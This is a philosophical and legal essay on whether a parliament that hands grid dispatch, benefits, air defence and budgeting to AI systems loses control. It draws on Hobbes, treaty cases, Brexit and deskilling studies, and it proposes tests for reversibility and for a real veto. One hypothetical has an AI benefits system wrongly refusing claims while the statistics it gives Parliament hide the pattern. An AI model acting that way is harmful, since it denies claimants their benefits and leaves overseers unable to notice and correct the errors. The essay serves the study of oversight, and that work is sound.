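Thomas Hobbes defended total and binding authorisation in *Leviathan* (1651). He argued that people escape a war of all against all by agreeing with one another to give up the right to govern themselves to a sovereign, and to accept everything the sovereign does as their own act. It follows, for Hobbes, that the sovereign can't wrong a subject, because the subject is the author of whatever the sovereign does. The subjects can't lawfully replace him, and he can't break the agreement, because they made it with each other and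 not with him. Hobbes allowed two exceptions. Nobody can give up the right to resist being killed, and the duty to obey lasts only as long as the sovereign can protect people.

Even Hobbes doesn't support the conclusion that nothing was lost. He describes the subjects as giving up a right. Their authorisation makes them responsible for the sovereign's acts, but the sovereign still decides what those acts are. A subject who hated a new tax would still be its author, in Hobbes's sense, but would have no say over it. The no-loss argument is plausible partly because "we authorised it" does establish who is responsible for a decision, but it doesn't establish who can now change it.

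Rousseau, in *The Social Contract* (1762), denied that a people can do what Hobbes described. He held that sovereignty is the exercise of the general will, meaning the will of the citizens directed at their common good, and that it can never be given away. A people can transfer power to others but not its will, because it can say that it wants what a ruler wants today but can't commit to wanting whatever he will want tomorrow. Rousseau argued that a people that simply promises to obey stops being a people, so the ruler doesn't acquire its sovereignty. On this view, if humans handed over all authority to AI systems, they could lose control without the AI systems or anyone else gaining it.

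The distinction between power and will also helps with an objection listed on the AI Impacts wiki. The objection is to an argument that people will allocate most decisions to more competent AI systems, and that humans will lose control of the future if AI systems make most decisions. The objection is that owning far superior software doesn't generally seem to disempower people, even when the software makes many "decisions" while carrying out their will.

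That is a good defence of the grid handover. The dispatch system picks thousands of output levels a day, but people chose the aim, cheap and reliable electricity. It is a weaker defence of the budget handover, because deciding how much to spend on hospitals and how much on roads is a large part of how a public forms a collective aim. If Parliament told the system to tax and spend as it judged best, there would be no prior collective aim for the software to carry out. The benefits system falls between the two, since a claims rule always leaves open some questions about who counts as unable to work.

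In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that the law should not enforce a contract in which a person sells himself into slavery. He thought society should normally respect people's choices about their own lives because their freedom matters, but that this reason no longer applies when someone gives up all future use of his freedom in a single act. He thought the reasoning extended much further than slavery, and doubted that there were any contracts, except those about money, from which people should have no liberty at all to withdraw.

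Mill asked whether the law should enforce a contract in which a man sells himself into slavery, and he assumed that enforcing it would take away the man's freedom. His reasoning still challenges anyone who defends the handovers because Parliament chose them. If Parliament's choice is a reason to respect the handovers, then its ability to choose matters, and so does whether it can choose again.

The defender's best response is to narrow the third premise. All four handovers are delegations, so she can say that nobody loses control by exercising it *in a way that they can undo*. The narrower premise is much more plausible, but her argument now depends on whether Parliament can undo the handovers, and the votes to approve them don't settle that.

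### From each step to all of them

Even if no single handover caused a loss of control, the defender also needs to show that the four together did not, because groups can approve every part of something they would have rejected as a whole.

Suppose that Parliament has 100 members in four groups of 25, and that it votes separately on four handovers. Each group strongly opposes a different handover and mildly favours the other three. It loses four points from the one it opposes and gains one point from each of the others. Every handover then passes by 75 votes to 25, but all four together leave every group one point worse off. A vote on the whole package would have failed by 100 to nothing, but Parliament never held one, so four valid majorities produced a result that no member wanted. Ordinary laws can combine in the same way, and a legislature that notices can repeal one of them, provided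 that repeal still has an effect.

A new handover can also leave the state unable, in practice, to reverse earlier ones. Suppose the state employs 400 people with experience of running public functions by hand, and would need 250 of them to take over any one function in an emergency. After each handover 60 of them leave, so 340 remain after the first, 280 after the second and 220 after the third. Before the third vote, on air defence, reviewers would correctly report the same small staffing change as in the last two reviews. Yet this vote would leave the state unable to take back the benefits or grid decisions it handed over years earlier. In this case, a careful reviewer could identify the third handover as the decisive step by adding up the departures.

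Often no such number exists, as in the *sorites* paradox, which ancient writers attributed to the Greek philosopher Eubulides. One grain of sand is not a heap. Adding one grain to something that isn't a heap never makes it a heap. Therefore a million grains are not a heap. The corresponding argument about control is that a parliament that decides everything is plainly in control, and no single small transfer turns a parliament that is in control into one that isn't, so a parliament that has transferred everything is still in control.

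Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with the claim that a single grain never makes the difference between a heap and a non-heap. Some think an exact number of grains makes a heap, but nobody can know which. Others think "heap" has many acceptable cut-off points, and a different grain makes the difference at each one. A third group thinks being a heap is a matter of degree, so each added grain makes "this is a heap" slightly truer. On all three views, a million grains can be a heap, and a long series of harmless-looking transfers can end in a loss of control.

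The paradox also works in reverse. A parliament that decides nothing has no control, and returning one small decision to it never seems to restore control, so it would seem that returning any number of them could not. People who infer from a long series of transfers that control must have been lost make the same mistake as the defender. The paradox shows only that the lack of a decisive step is no evidence that control survived.

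### Consent between states

International lawyers have had to settle similar questions because governments often sign treaties that limit what their countries may do. The first such case before the Permanent Court of International Justice arose from an incident in March 1921, when the Kiel Canal authorities in Germany turned away the *Wimbledon*, an English steamer chartered by a French company. The ship was carrying 4,200 tons of munitions and artillery stores to Poland, which was formally still at war with Russia, and German neutrality orders prohibited such cargoes. But in the Treaty of Versailles Germany had agreed to keep the canal open to the ships of all nations at peace with it.

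In the *Case of the S.S. "Wimbledon"* (1923, *Series A*), Germany argued before the Permanent Court of International Justice that its rights as a neutral were an essential part of its sovereignty and could not be renounced in advance. The majority disagreed, declining to regard a treaty by which a state undertakes to do or not do "a particular act" as an abandonment of sovereignty. Such a treaty restricts how the state may use its sovereign rights, but the right to enter into engagements "is an attribute of State sovereignty". Three judges dissented.

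This is an excellent statement of the defender's view that binding oneself is a way of exercising control. The view also has a practical justification, since a state that couldn't make binding promises would have fewer options. Nobody would trade with it on credit or sign a peace treaty with it.

But the majority were discussing particular acts, and letting ships through a canal leaves a government free to decide nearly everything else. Their reasoning doesn't imply that a state could make any number of such promises and remain in control. They also cited the 1903 treaty by which Panama granted the United States "in perpetuity the use, occupation and control" of the canal zone. Panama was exercising its sovereignty when it made the grant, but for most of the twentieth century it had little say over what happened in the zone. It got the canal back in 1999 only because the United States had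 agreed to this in new treaties.

In a dispute over Austria, the judges had to decide when consent goes too far. The peace treaty of 1919 made Austria's independence "inalienable" unless the Council of the League of Nations consented. In 1922, when other states gave it financial help, Austria also promised not to threaten its economic independence by granting any state special or exclusive advantages. In March 1931 Germany and Austria agreed to form a customs union. They would share one tariff, abolish most duties between them and negotiate trade treaties jointly where possible. Neither would ratify such a treaty without the other. Either country could leave the union after three years.

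In *Customs Régime between Germany and Austria* (1931), the Permanent Court of International Justice defined a state's independence as its "sole right of decision" in economic, political, financial and other matters. It defined alienation as any *voluntary* act by which a state loses its independence or subordinates its will to another's. Under this definition, a state can lose its independence by its own free choice.

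The majority did not think that the customs union was an alienation, partly because Austria could leave it. By eight votes to seven, they still found it incompatible with the promise of 1922, because the arrangement, considered as a whole rather than clause by clause, was likely to threaten Austria's economic independence. The Spectator (1931) reported that the judges split seven to seven on whether it also violated the peace treaty. The seven dissenters couldn't see how the union would endanger Austria's independence.

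The Italian judge Dionisio Anzilotti voted with the majority for his own reasons, which he gave in *Individual Opinion by M. Anzilotti* (1931). He defined independence narrowly, as a legal matter. A state is independent as long as no other state has legal authority over it, however burdensome its treaties are and however much it depends on its neighbours in practice. By that standard the invented state could hand every public function to software and remain completely independent, because no AI system has legal authority over Parliament, which shows how little the legal definition covers.

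He then distinguished acts that alienate independence from acts that leave it "formally intact" but expose it to danger. Austria had promised to avoid both. He thought the wider promise was meant to let the Council step in before some final and perhaps inevitable act. Whether an act is dangerous depends on the circumstances. A similar union with Czechoslovakia would probably have caused no difficulty, but Germany's economy was far larger than Austria's, and a strong movement in both countries already wanted political union.

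Anzilotti gave little weight to Austria's right to withdraw for the same reason. He wrote that human will has only limited influence over social forces of that kind, and that the consequences would probably follow despite the precautions in the agreement. His prediction was never tested, because the two governments dropped the plan two days before the judges announced their opinion, and Germany used troops when it annexed Austria in 1938.

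Two of these points carry over to the invented state. First, Parliament's revocation statute is a withdrawal clause, and it may do little if competition with other countries or the cost of rehiring staff discourages Parliament from using it. Second, a handover that endangers Parliament's control may be a bad idea, but Parliament hasn't lost control until the danger materialises. The majority also insisted on this distinction, comparing it to the difference between a risk and the event itself.

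### The power to allocate powers

The European Union's Lisbon Treaty, signed in 2007, raised the problem of accumulated transfers more directly, because Germany had been transferring powers to European institutions since the 1950s. Members of the Bundestag, the lower house of the German parliament, were among those who challenged the treaty in court. According to *The Constitution says yes [but…] to the Lisbon Treaty*, they argued that the government was delegating powers it had no competence to delegate, and that it was delegating so many that it undermined parliament's authority. Grimm's discussion of the case in *Defending Sovereign Statehood against Transforming the European Union into a State* also covers the "creeping evisceration" of the state's authority to legislate.

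The German Federal Constitutional Court (2009) allowed the Lisbon Treaty and accepted that Germany could transfer extensive powers. But it held that the constitution permits membership only in an association of states that remain sovereign, whose "fundamental order" stays subject to its members' decisions. The member states remain "masters of the Treaties", in the judgment's words (quoted in Halberstam and Möllers 2009). The court also held that Germany's institutions may not transfer the power to decide who has which powers, which German lawyers call *Kompetenz-Kompetenz*.

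*First-order control* is power over particular decisions, such as how much to pay a claimant. *Second-order control* is power over who holds which powers. A state can hand over many decisions and keep second-order control, or lose second-order control while still making many decisions itself. For example, a provincial government that runs its own schools lacks second-order control over them if the national parliament can take them away.

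In the invented state, Parliament has de jure second-order control because of the revocation statute. Suppose that in the ninth year it lets the budget system decide which other functions software should run. Parliament has then delegated second-order control as well. It could still cancel the arrangement, so it hasn't alienated anything. But functions could now move to AI systems without another vote.

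The Lisbon Treaty let European governments change some voting rules from unanimity to majority without a new treaty that national parliaments would have to ratify. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court required a German law before the country's representative could agree to such a change. The court upheld the law approving the treaty but not the accompanying law on parliament's rights, as the German Bundestag's *The judgment of the Federal Constitutional Court on the Treaty of Lisbon* (2009) reports. Parliament had to pass a stronger version of the second law before Germany could ratify the treaty.

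The judges didn't think second-order control was enough. Wohlfahrt (2009) notes that besides sovereignty they considered whether the Bundestag kept "sufficiently weighty" responsibilities of its own. They named areas in which a democracy particularly needs room to decide for itself, including the use of force, basic decisions on taxing and spending, and the shaping of living conditions in a welfare state. Three of the invented state's four functions come close to this list. The judges had a European organisation in mind, and they didn't rule out every transfer in these areas. Still, their reasoning suggests why a parliament that had lent out every power except the power to lend would be in a poor position. If its members no longer decided anything of substance, they would have little basis for judging whether others were using those powers well.

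The judgment also gives reason to question the premise that the entitled body approved each transfer. The Bundestag may transfer individual powers, but only the German people can decide to give up Germany's existence as a sovereign state. So a body's right to delegate powers may not include a right to give up the authority to delegate.

### "Lost" or "given up"

Someone might accept all this and still object to the word "lost", because people lose things by accident and give them up on purpose. On this view, a parliament that votes its powers away has given up control rather than lost it.

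In ordinary English, a loss can be voluntary. A gambler loses his savings although he placed every bet himself, and a country that joins a federation loses its seat at the United Nations. Anzilotti explained "alienate" in the Austrian treaty as possibly meaning "lose of one's own accord", which would be a contradiction if losses had to be involuntary. The verb "lose" can mean that someone no longer has something, or it can also describe how that happened. The first meaning is more useful in definitions of loss of control. People are equally unable to influence how benefits are paid whether their parliament voted to give up that power, lost it through oversight or had it taken by force.

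The choice of word still affects whom citizens can blame and who investigates. If Parliament gave up control, citizens have a complaint against Parliament but may have none against the company that supplied the software, whereas if somebody took control without permission, they have a complaint against whoever took it. A regulator whose remit covers only "losses", in the sense of accidents, has no reason to investigate a lawful vote.

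"Given up" also does not fit everything that went in the handovers. People give up only what they know they are parting with. Someone who gives away a coat with a ring forgotten in the pocket gives up the coat but loses the ring. Parliament gave up deciding benefit claims, but it lost the check that reluctant caseworkers had provided, even in the narrow sense of "lost", because nobody had noticed that the check existed. Anyone who insists on "given up" has to show that the members who voted knew what they were giving up.

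### Approval by people who are no longer there

In the fortieth year of the invented state, perhaps no sitting member of Parliament had voted for any of the handovers, and many voters had been born after all four. For these people, the first premise means only that somebody else authorised the transfers. Many of them never had any control over the grid, so as individuals they can't have lost it. If anyone lost control, it was the public as a body that continues while its members change.

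The defender's best reply relies on the same continuity. States keep promises that earlier governments made, and creditors lend for thirty years because they expect this. In the *Wimbledon* case, the Permanent Court of International Justice cited canal agreements that were meant to last for ever. Later members of Parliament have also had forty years to revoke the handovers, and the defender can treat their inaction as consent.

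Rousseau argued that even if a man could give up his own liberty, he couldn't give up his children's, because it belongs to them. Thomas Jefferson reached a similar view in a letter to James Madison in September 1789, arguing that the earth belongs to the living. He calculated from mortality tables that most of the adults alive at any time would be dead in about 19 years, and concluded that every constitution and law should expire after that time. Madison replied that the living also inherit what the dead built, and that people who don't repeal a law can be taken to accept it.

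Jefferson had anticipated the point about repeal. He wrote that the power to repeal a law would be as good as automatic expiry only if government worked so perfectly that the majority could always get its way fairly and without impediment. If the handovers expired automatically, each would lapse unless the living voted to renew it, so nobody would have to infer their consent from silence. But if the power stations would stop when the mandate lapsed, members would have to vote for renewal whatever they thought of the system, and their votes would be very weak evidence of what they wanted.

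## Whether the function can in practice be taken back

Jefferson's expiry dates would help only if parliament could let a mandate lapse without losing the electricity supply. That depends on *practical reversibility*, the ability of humans to take a function back in time and without intolerable consequences. Many definitions of loss of control rely on this idea, but they use different versions of it. As Stix and colleagues point out, the European code doesn't imply that a loss of control is irreversible, whereas several other definitions imply that recovery would be extremely difficult or impossible.

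### What taking a function back requires

People who call a handover "revocable" may mean that the law allows it to end, that somebody can switch the system off, that humans could do the work afterwards, or that the government is able to decide to end it. Each of these can be missing while the others are in place, as the table shows for the invented state's electricity grid.

| What is needed | How it might be missing on its own |
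|---|---|
| Legal right to revoke | Parliament approved a thirty-year contract that neither side can end early |
| Technical means to switch the system off | Only the supplier holds the credentials |
| Human capacity to do the work afterwards | The dispatchers have retired |
| Political ability to decide | Most members want the grid back, but few will risk a blackout before an election |

The invented Parliament is assumed to have the legal right, but the case doesn't specify the other three. Definitions that mention shutdown, such as the European code's, cover only the technical means. Those matter a great deal if a system is doing damage, but they don't put anyone back in charge of the grid.

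Political ability is the hardest of the four to judge from outside, because a majority that looks impossible in a quiet year may form within a week of a scandal. It also depends on the other three. A member who votes against taking the grid back may reasonably believe that nobody could run it, and might vote differently if the state had dispatchers.

### A test, applied to the electricity grid

A function is recoverable if the time needed to restore adequate human performance (R) is no longer than the time society can do without the function (T), and if the cost is bearable. Performance is adequate if it meets the need, so human dispatchers might qualify even if they wasted more fuel than the software did.

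Suppose that running the grid by hand takes 400 trained dispatchers, that 60 are left, and that the state can train 80 a year. Training the missing 340 would take 4.25 years, which is R. If the country can stand three days of serious disruption before water pumps and hospitals fail, then T is three days and R is about 500 times T.

The figure of 4.25 years is optimistic because it assumes that no dispatchers leave. If 5% left each year, recovery would take about five years. If 20% left each year, the number of dispatchers would approach 400 but never reach it.

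Training more people, probably the first idea of a government that wanted to pass the test, would not be enough. Doubling the intake to 160 a year would cut R to a little over two years, but T is three days. Training 340 people in three days would require an intake of more than 41,000 a year. Batteries and backup generators might stretch T to two weeks, which is still far too short.

To be able to take the function back within three days, the state would have to keep all 400 dispatchers rather than 60, because only people who already know the work can take over that quickly. If each of the extra 340 costs $100,000 a year in salary and practice, that comes to $34 million a year, and Parliament could debate whether this is a fair price for being able to change its mind. The state could also reduce the number of people needed. If 60 people could run a reduced grid by hand, supplying only hospitals,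 water and telephones, that part of the function would be recoverable at once. Either measure is cheap before the dispatchers retire, but afterwards the state would have to wait years for it.

A good objection to this example is that Parliament could leave the software running while it trained new dispatchers, so the 4.25 years would be a wait and not a blackout. That's true if the system still works and Parliament wants the function back for a reason such as principle or cost. It isn't true if a hostile government has broken into the system or the supplier has gone bankrupt. It may not be true if Parliament has stopped trusting the system, because it would still have to rely on it for four years. So whether a function can be recovered depends partly on why Parliament wants it back, and the most urgent reasons also tend to make T shortest.

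No one can determine R from a statute, and estimates made without a practical test are likely to be too low. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a RAND report that mainly models which groups of people and AI systems can settle a decision, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making. They say that being able to do so would require maintaining human expertise, institutional knowledge and the means of deliberating together. For the grid, the obvious assessment is a drill in which people run it by hand for a night.

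### How fast skills fade

The best-known evidence on skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such software at the end of 2021 and then used it on some days and not others. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and in 22.4% of 648 patients after.

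That is a fall of six percentage points, or about a fifth of the original rate. It is probably the source of the figure of about 6% in the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the study has serious weaknesses. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres filled the gap with patients from their waiting lists, so they did almost twice as many examinations in the second period. The data also don't include how long the doctors spent looking. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises the published objections and adds that the number of advanced growths found per examination did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, concludes that evidence of this kind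 doesn't establish how large or lasting the effect is.

A newer Norwegian trial comes closer to testing reversibility because it removed the software after doctors had used it. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations. The doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 29.7% of examinations before they had the software, 31.5% with it and 30.0% after its removal. Among the six experienced doctors, three found fewer polyps at the end than at the start and three found more.

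Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two results may be compatible. When the Polish doctors' unassisted work got worse, they were still using the software on other days, so the effect may wear off once the software is gone. If so, R for this skill is short. But the trial can't rule out a modest lasting loss. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower afterwards (95% confidence interval 24% lower to 12% higher).

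Neither study is much evidence about the invented grid. A doctor who uses the software still holds the instrument, looks at the screen and decides what to remove, so she practises most of the skill every day, whereas the invented dispatchers did no dispatching for years.

Randomised experiments give firmer evidence of cause but cover much shorter periods. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), people recruited online solved fraction problems, some with OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar that disappeared without warning before the last three problems. Those who lost GPT-5 solved 57% of the last three, against 74% for people who had worked alone throughout. The experiment excluded anyone who solved too few of the earlier problems, but weak participants with GPT-5 could pass by copying its answers. A second experiment fixed this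 with an unaided pretest, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%. People who said they had mainly asked for answers did worst, at 65%, while those who had asked for hints did about as well as people without AI. Participants chose how to use GPT-5, though, so the difference between these groups may have other causes.

The results probably measure how hard people were willing to try once the help was gone, since people don't forget fractions in fifteen minutes. In the first experiment, they also skipped more problems. Willingness to try matters for taking a function back, because relearning it would be slow and dull compared with leaving the software on.

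How people use AI seems to affect how much skill they keep. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, people who requested AI help did worse after it was removed, but how much they still reasoned for themselves predicted their skill better than how often they had asked for help. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that people who got feedback on how they were using an assistant did about as well on an unaided test as people who had never had one. A ministry could apply this by making officials write down their own answer to some claims before they see the system's.

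### When nobody ever learned

*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, argues that a skill lost through disuse can in principle be recovered simply by practising it again. That works for someone who once had the skill, but *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, a position paper of the European Society for Organ Transplantation, warns of "never-skilling", in which clinicians rely on AI before they have developed the core skills. It recommends regular practice with the AI switched off. Some early evidence of never-skilling comes from a study by Shen and Tamkin of 52 novice software engineers, described in *Brainrot* (2026). Those with AI assistance understood code less well and were worse at debugging, without being significantly faster.

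The invented state would face one problem around the tenth year and the other around the fortieth. In the tenth year, it could call back retired dispatchers for a refresher course. By the fortieth, it would need to train beginners and might have nobody to teach them.

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models how a whole community could reach that point. In the model, a good decision takes both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as a patient's symptoms. People who work out a case for themselves learn about both. The general knowledge they gain goes into a common stock that later generations can use, but they get no reward for adding to it. AI gives them good advice on the particular case, so they work out less for themselves and add less to the stock.

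Suppose that X is the stock of general knowledge, measured by how precisely people can estimate the facts, L is what they add in one period, and s is how much the world changes between periods, which makes old knowledge less accurate. The stock in the next period is

1 ÷ (s + 1 ÷ (X + L)).

If s is 0.1, a stock of 4 stays at 4 as long as people add about 2.67 each period. If AI reduces what they add to 1, the stock falls to 3.33 in the next period and 3.02 in the one after. It would level off at about 2.7 if people kept adding 1. But in the model, people who know less in general get less value from advice on a particular case, so they have less reason to make an effort and L falls again.

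How far the stock of general knowledge falls depends on how much people cut their effort when the reward for it drops. If a 1% drop in the reward cuts effort by less than 4%, the stock settles at a lower level but survives. If it cuts effort by more than 4%, the stock has a tipping point, below which each generation learns less than the last until no general knowledge remains. More accurate AI raises the tipping point, and beyond a certain accuracy the stock cannot sustain itself, however much the community knew at the start. Acemoglu and colleagues call this outcome knowledge collapse.

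In the model, when people respond strongly, there may be a tipping point in the stock of knowledge even without AI. If the stock falls below that point while the AI is in use, it will keep shrinking even after the AI is switched off. When people respond less strongly, any remaining knowledge can grow again once the AI is off.

The 4% figure is a condition in the model, not a measurement, and such a strong response seems unlikely in professions that require years of training. Acemoglu and colleagues say that professional standards make effort less sensitive to its rewards. They also assume that advice on a particular case is useless without general knowledge and, in the basic version of the model, that AI adds nothing to that knowledge. When they let AI generate some knowledge of its own, the stock of general knowledge falls to a low level instead of to zero. But AI-generated knowledge would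 help people take a function back only if they could understand and use it.

### Brexit

Britain's departure from the European Union shows what taking powers back can involve. Britain joined the European Community, the EU's predecessor, in 1973 and handed it trade negotiations with other countries. Over the following decades, European institutions also took over or began to share decisions on farm subsidies, fishing quotas, chemical safety and much else. In a June 2016 referendum, 51.9% of voters chose to leave.

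Britain's legal right to leave the European Union was clear, but deciding how to use it was difficult. Article 50 of the Treaty on European Union, in force since 2009, lets a member withdraw two years after giving notice, or earlier if the two sides agree on terms. The Supreme Court ruled in January 2017 that ministers needed an Act of Parliament before they could give notice. In early 2019 the House of Commons rejected the withdrawal agreement three times, and Britain had to ask the other members for more time. It left on 31 January 2020, more than three and a half years and two general elections after the referendum.

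Officials meanwhile had to rebuild the necessary staff and expertise. The government set up a trade department within weeks of the referendum, but few British officials had negotiated a trade agreement. In 2017 it appointed a New Zealander, Crawford Falconer, as its chief adviser on negotiations. The nuclear regulator had to recruit and train inspectors to take over from European inspectors in checking that nobody diverted civil nuclear material to weapons. England began replacing European farm subsidies in 2021 and planned to take seven years. The National Audit Office found that departments had spent at least £4.4 billion on preparations by the day Britain left the EU, and that 22,000 civil servants were working on them at the peak in October 2019.

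Britain could bear such a long recovery because the old arrangements kept working in the meantime. The European Union agreed to leave nearly all of them in place until the end of 2020. Parliament had also passed an Act in 2018 that copied European law into British law, so that no field would be without rules on the first day. Both measures lengthened T. The other members could have refused the extra time, and a supplier of AI systems could likewise refuse to keep one running for a customer that had decided to leave.

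The copied law shows that a right can exceed the capacity to use it. Parliament could now change thousands of European rules as it liked. In 2022 the government introduced a bill under which most of them would expire at the end of 2023 unless ministers chose to keep them. This was close to Jefferson's proposal. Officials then spent much of their time working out which rules the country could not do without. In May 2023 the government dropped the general expiry and instead listed about 600 laws for repeal.

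Brexit is a hopeful precedent for the invented state, since Britain recovered most of what it had handed over after more than forty years. But people had performed those functions throughout, so Britain could hire staff who had done the same work in Brussels or in other countries, and could copy rules that people had written for people to apply. If every country had handed dispatch to AI systems, the invented state would have no foreign dispatchers to recruit.

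### Irreversible acts by people in control

Practical reversibility is a plausible criterion, but it seems to classify some ordinary exercises of control as losses of control. Between 2011 and 2014 the United States removed two dams on the Elwha River in Washington State, under a law Congress passed in 1992. Rebuilding them would be very expensive, yet removing them was an exercise of control over the river, and few people would call it a loss of control.

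The criterion applies to functions, but the removal was a single decision. Public bodies still decide who may fish in the Elwha and whether anyone may build on it, although the demolition removed some of their options, as most large projects do.

A binding treaty is a harder case because it does settle recurring decisions in advance, as Germany's promise to keep the Kiel Canal open did. States have good reasons to make such promises. The criterion implies only that a state has less control over the matter afterwards, whatever it received in return.

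How much control is lost depends on how long the functions would take to recover and how many were handed over. A function that would take four years to recover is a much greater loss than one that would take two months, and one that nobody could ever recover is a greater loss still. Handing over energy, defence and the budget is likewise a greater loss than handing over one canal by treaty. Brexit recovered only part of what had been handed over, since many European rules on goods still apply in Northern Ireland. Recovering twenty functions at once would also take longer for each function than recovering one alone, because the state couldn't draw staff, money and political attention from elsewhere.

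Telephone exchanges raise a stronger objection to the criterion. Operators used to connect calls by hand. The last hand-cranked exchange in the United States, in Bryant Pond, Maine, closed in 1983, and no country could now return to connecting its calls by hand within a tolerable period. The function is therefore unrecoverable by this test, but hardly anyone thinks humans have lost control of the telephone network.

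Part of the reply is that connecting a call involves almost no judgement, because the caller has already decided whom to ring. People can also replace one exchange with another and change the rules it follows. So perhaps "taking back" a function should require only that people can move it to a different system that does what they want, even if they can't do the work by hand. For the grid, R would then be the time it takes to install a rival supplier's software, which might be a few weeks.

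This looser version is reasonable where people can say what they want and check that they are getting it. It is weak where every available system shares the same fault, for instance because all the suppliers built on the same underlying model. It also fits the budget badly, because Parliament doesn't take the decision back by replacing one system that sets hospital spending with another.

### Reversible arrangements that nobody reverses

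The criterion can also be too generous. Suppose the invented state keeps 500 caseworkers on standby for benefit claims and has shown in drills that they can take over within a week. Emergency payments could support claimants for two weeks, so R is shorter than T. The cost is modest, and Parliament has the right and the votes to act. In the fifth year, the system starts to refuse claims from about 3,000 people a year whose illnesses come and go. Few of them appeal. Parliament's statistics come from the same system, and they show normal spending and short waiting times.

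Parliament could stop this within a week, but it has no reason to because it doesn't know there is anything to check. It is more like a driver asleep at the wheel, who could steer if she woke up, than like the official who knows there are claims to check but has stopped bothering. So a defender of the arrangement can't use the official's case to argue that Parliament has control and isn't using it.

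One way to repair the test is to measure the delay from when things go wrong, not from when people decide to act. The time to notice the problem, plus the time to decide, plus R, must then be no longer than T, which now means how long people can bear the problem itself. If refused claimants start to lose their homes after six months, and nobody notices the pattern for three years, the benefits system fails the test even though the switch back takes only a week.

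The longer sum also makes the cases comparable. With the grid, people notice a failure in seconds, and nearly all the delay is in rebuilding the workforce. With Brexit, much of the delay was in deciding. With the benefits system, nearly all of it is in noticing, which the state can't shorten by keeping more caseworkers on standby. It would need people who review refused claims and can tell a wrong refusal from a right one, so whether the system passes the repaired test depends partly on what people understand.

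## Whether people can in practice refuse

People can keep a say over a function without taking it back, by refusing particular decisions or proposals. In the invented state, Parliament votes on the AI system's draft budget every year and may reject it. Suppose the law also requires an official to approve each benefit decision before it takes effect, and lets an officer cancel any launch by the air-defence system. People then formally hold a veto over three of the four functions.

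A *real veto* is a power to refuse that its holder can use. The holder needs time to consider the proposal, enough information to decide whether to refuse it, an alternative they can live with, and independence from whoever made the proposal. Someone who meets all four conditions has a real veto even if they approve every proposal.

### How a veto fails

Suppose the benefits system makes 12,000 decisions a day and 20 reviewers share them. If each reviewer works seven hours a day, they have 42 seconds for each decision. That is long enough to notice a blank form but not to read a medical report. Even if the reviewers had the full file, caseworkers ready to redo any claim and no ties to the supplier, their approvals would still mean very little.

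Giving every decision 15 minutes would take 429 reviewers. The 20 could instead choose 560 decisions a day and spend 15 minutes on each. They would then have a real veto over fewer than 5% of decisions and none over the rest, though they would also learn something about the rest. The system's 3,000 wrong refusals a year are about one decision in a thousand if the office works 250 days a year, so a random sample of 560 a day would include one roughly every two days. A sample drawn only from refused claims would include many more.

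Time is no help to a reviewer whose screen shows only the system's recommendation. Software developers already have this problem with AI agents, which carry out a task by taking a series of actions and may ask the user to approve each one. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that the requests show commands and not what the commands would do to the user's files. One that looks routine runs a script, so the user who approves it authorises whatever the script contains. (A reviewer may also have all the information and not grasp it, which is a separate difficulty.)

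Even if Parliament had six months to study the draft budget, could see how it was worked out and owed the supplier nothing, it might be unable in practice to reject the draft if nobody else could write one. Rejection might leave nurses and soldiers unpaid, and members would approve almost anything to avoid that.

Reviewers can lack independence even when they have everything else they need to refuse. Suppose the company that supplies the benefits system also employs the reviewers and pays them for each claim they close. Every refusal then costs them money. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends that nobody who benefits from an AI system's output should also approve it.

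Officials often promise instead to keep a "human in the loop", meaning that a person takes part in an automated process. DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, objects in *The End of the Loop* that this phrase sets no threshold for how much the person must contribute. Whether someone is in the loop also depends on how the process is defined. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process is defined as driving the car, but only supervises it if it is defined as keeping a distance from the car in front. The four conditions set a threshold, but a rough one, since they don't specify how much time or information is enough.

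### How accountants judge a right to refuse

Accounting standards define thresholds of this kind because a company must combine its accounts with those of the companies it controls. Many countries use IFRS's *International Financial Reporting Standard 10 Consolidated Financial Statements* (2011), under which an investor has power over a company if the investor's existing rights give it the current ability to direct the activities that significantly affect the company's returns. Only *substantive* rights count, meaning those the holder has the practical ability to exercise.

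The standard lists barriers that can stop a right from being substantive. The terms may narrowly limit when the holder can act, or the holder may be unable to get the necessary information. A specialised service may have no other managers willing or able to provide it, which is the grid's problem. A right to remove managers is more likely to be substantive if an independent board holds it than if many shareholders would each have to agree.

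A right can still give its holder power if the holder has to wait to use it. A majority shareholder who must wait 30 days for a meeting has power if nobody can change the company's policies sooner. Someone who has contracted to buy a majority in six months does not, because the present shareholders can change the policies before then. The test is whether the holder can act by the time somebody has to decide, much as the test for recovering the grid compared R with T.

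*Protective* rights relate to fundamental changes or exceptional circumstances, and they guard the holder's interests without letting the holder run the business. A bank's right to seize a borrower's assets after missed payments is one example. An investor with only protective rights doesn't have power, however easy those rights are to exercise, and doesn't prevent anyone else from having it. By contrast, a substantive right to block ordinary decisions can prevent another party from having control, even if its holder can't propose anything.

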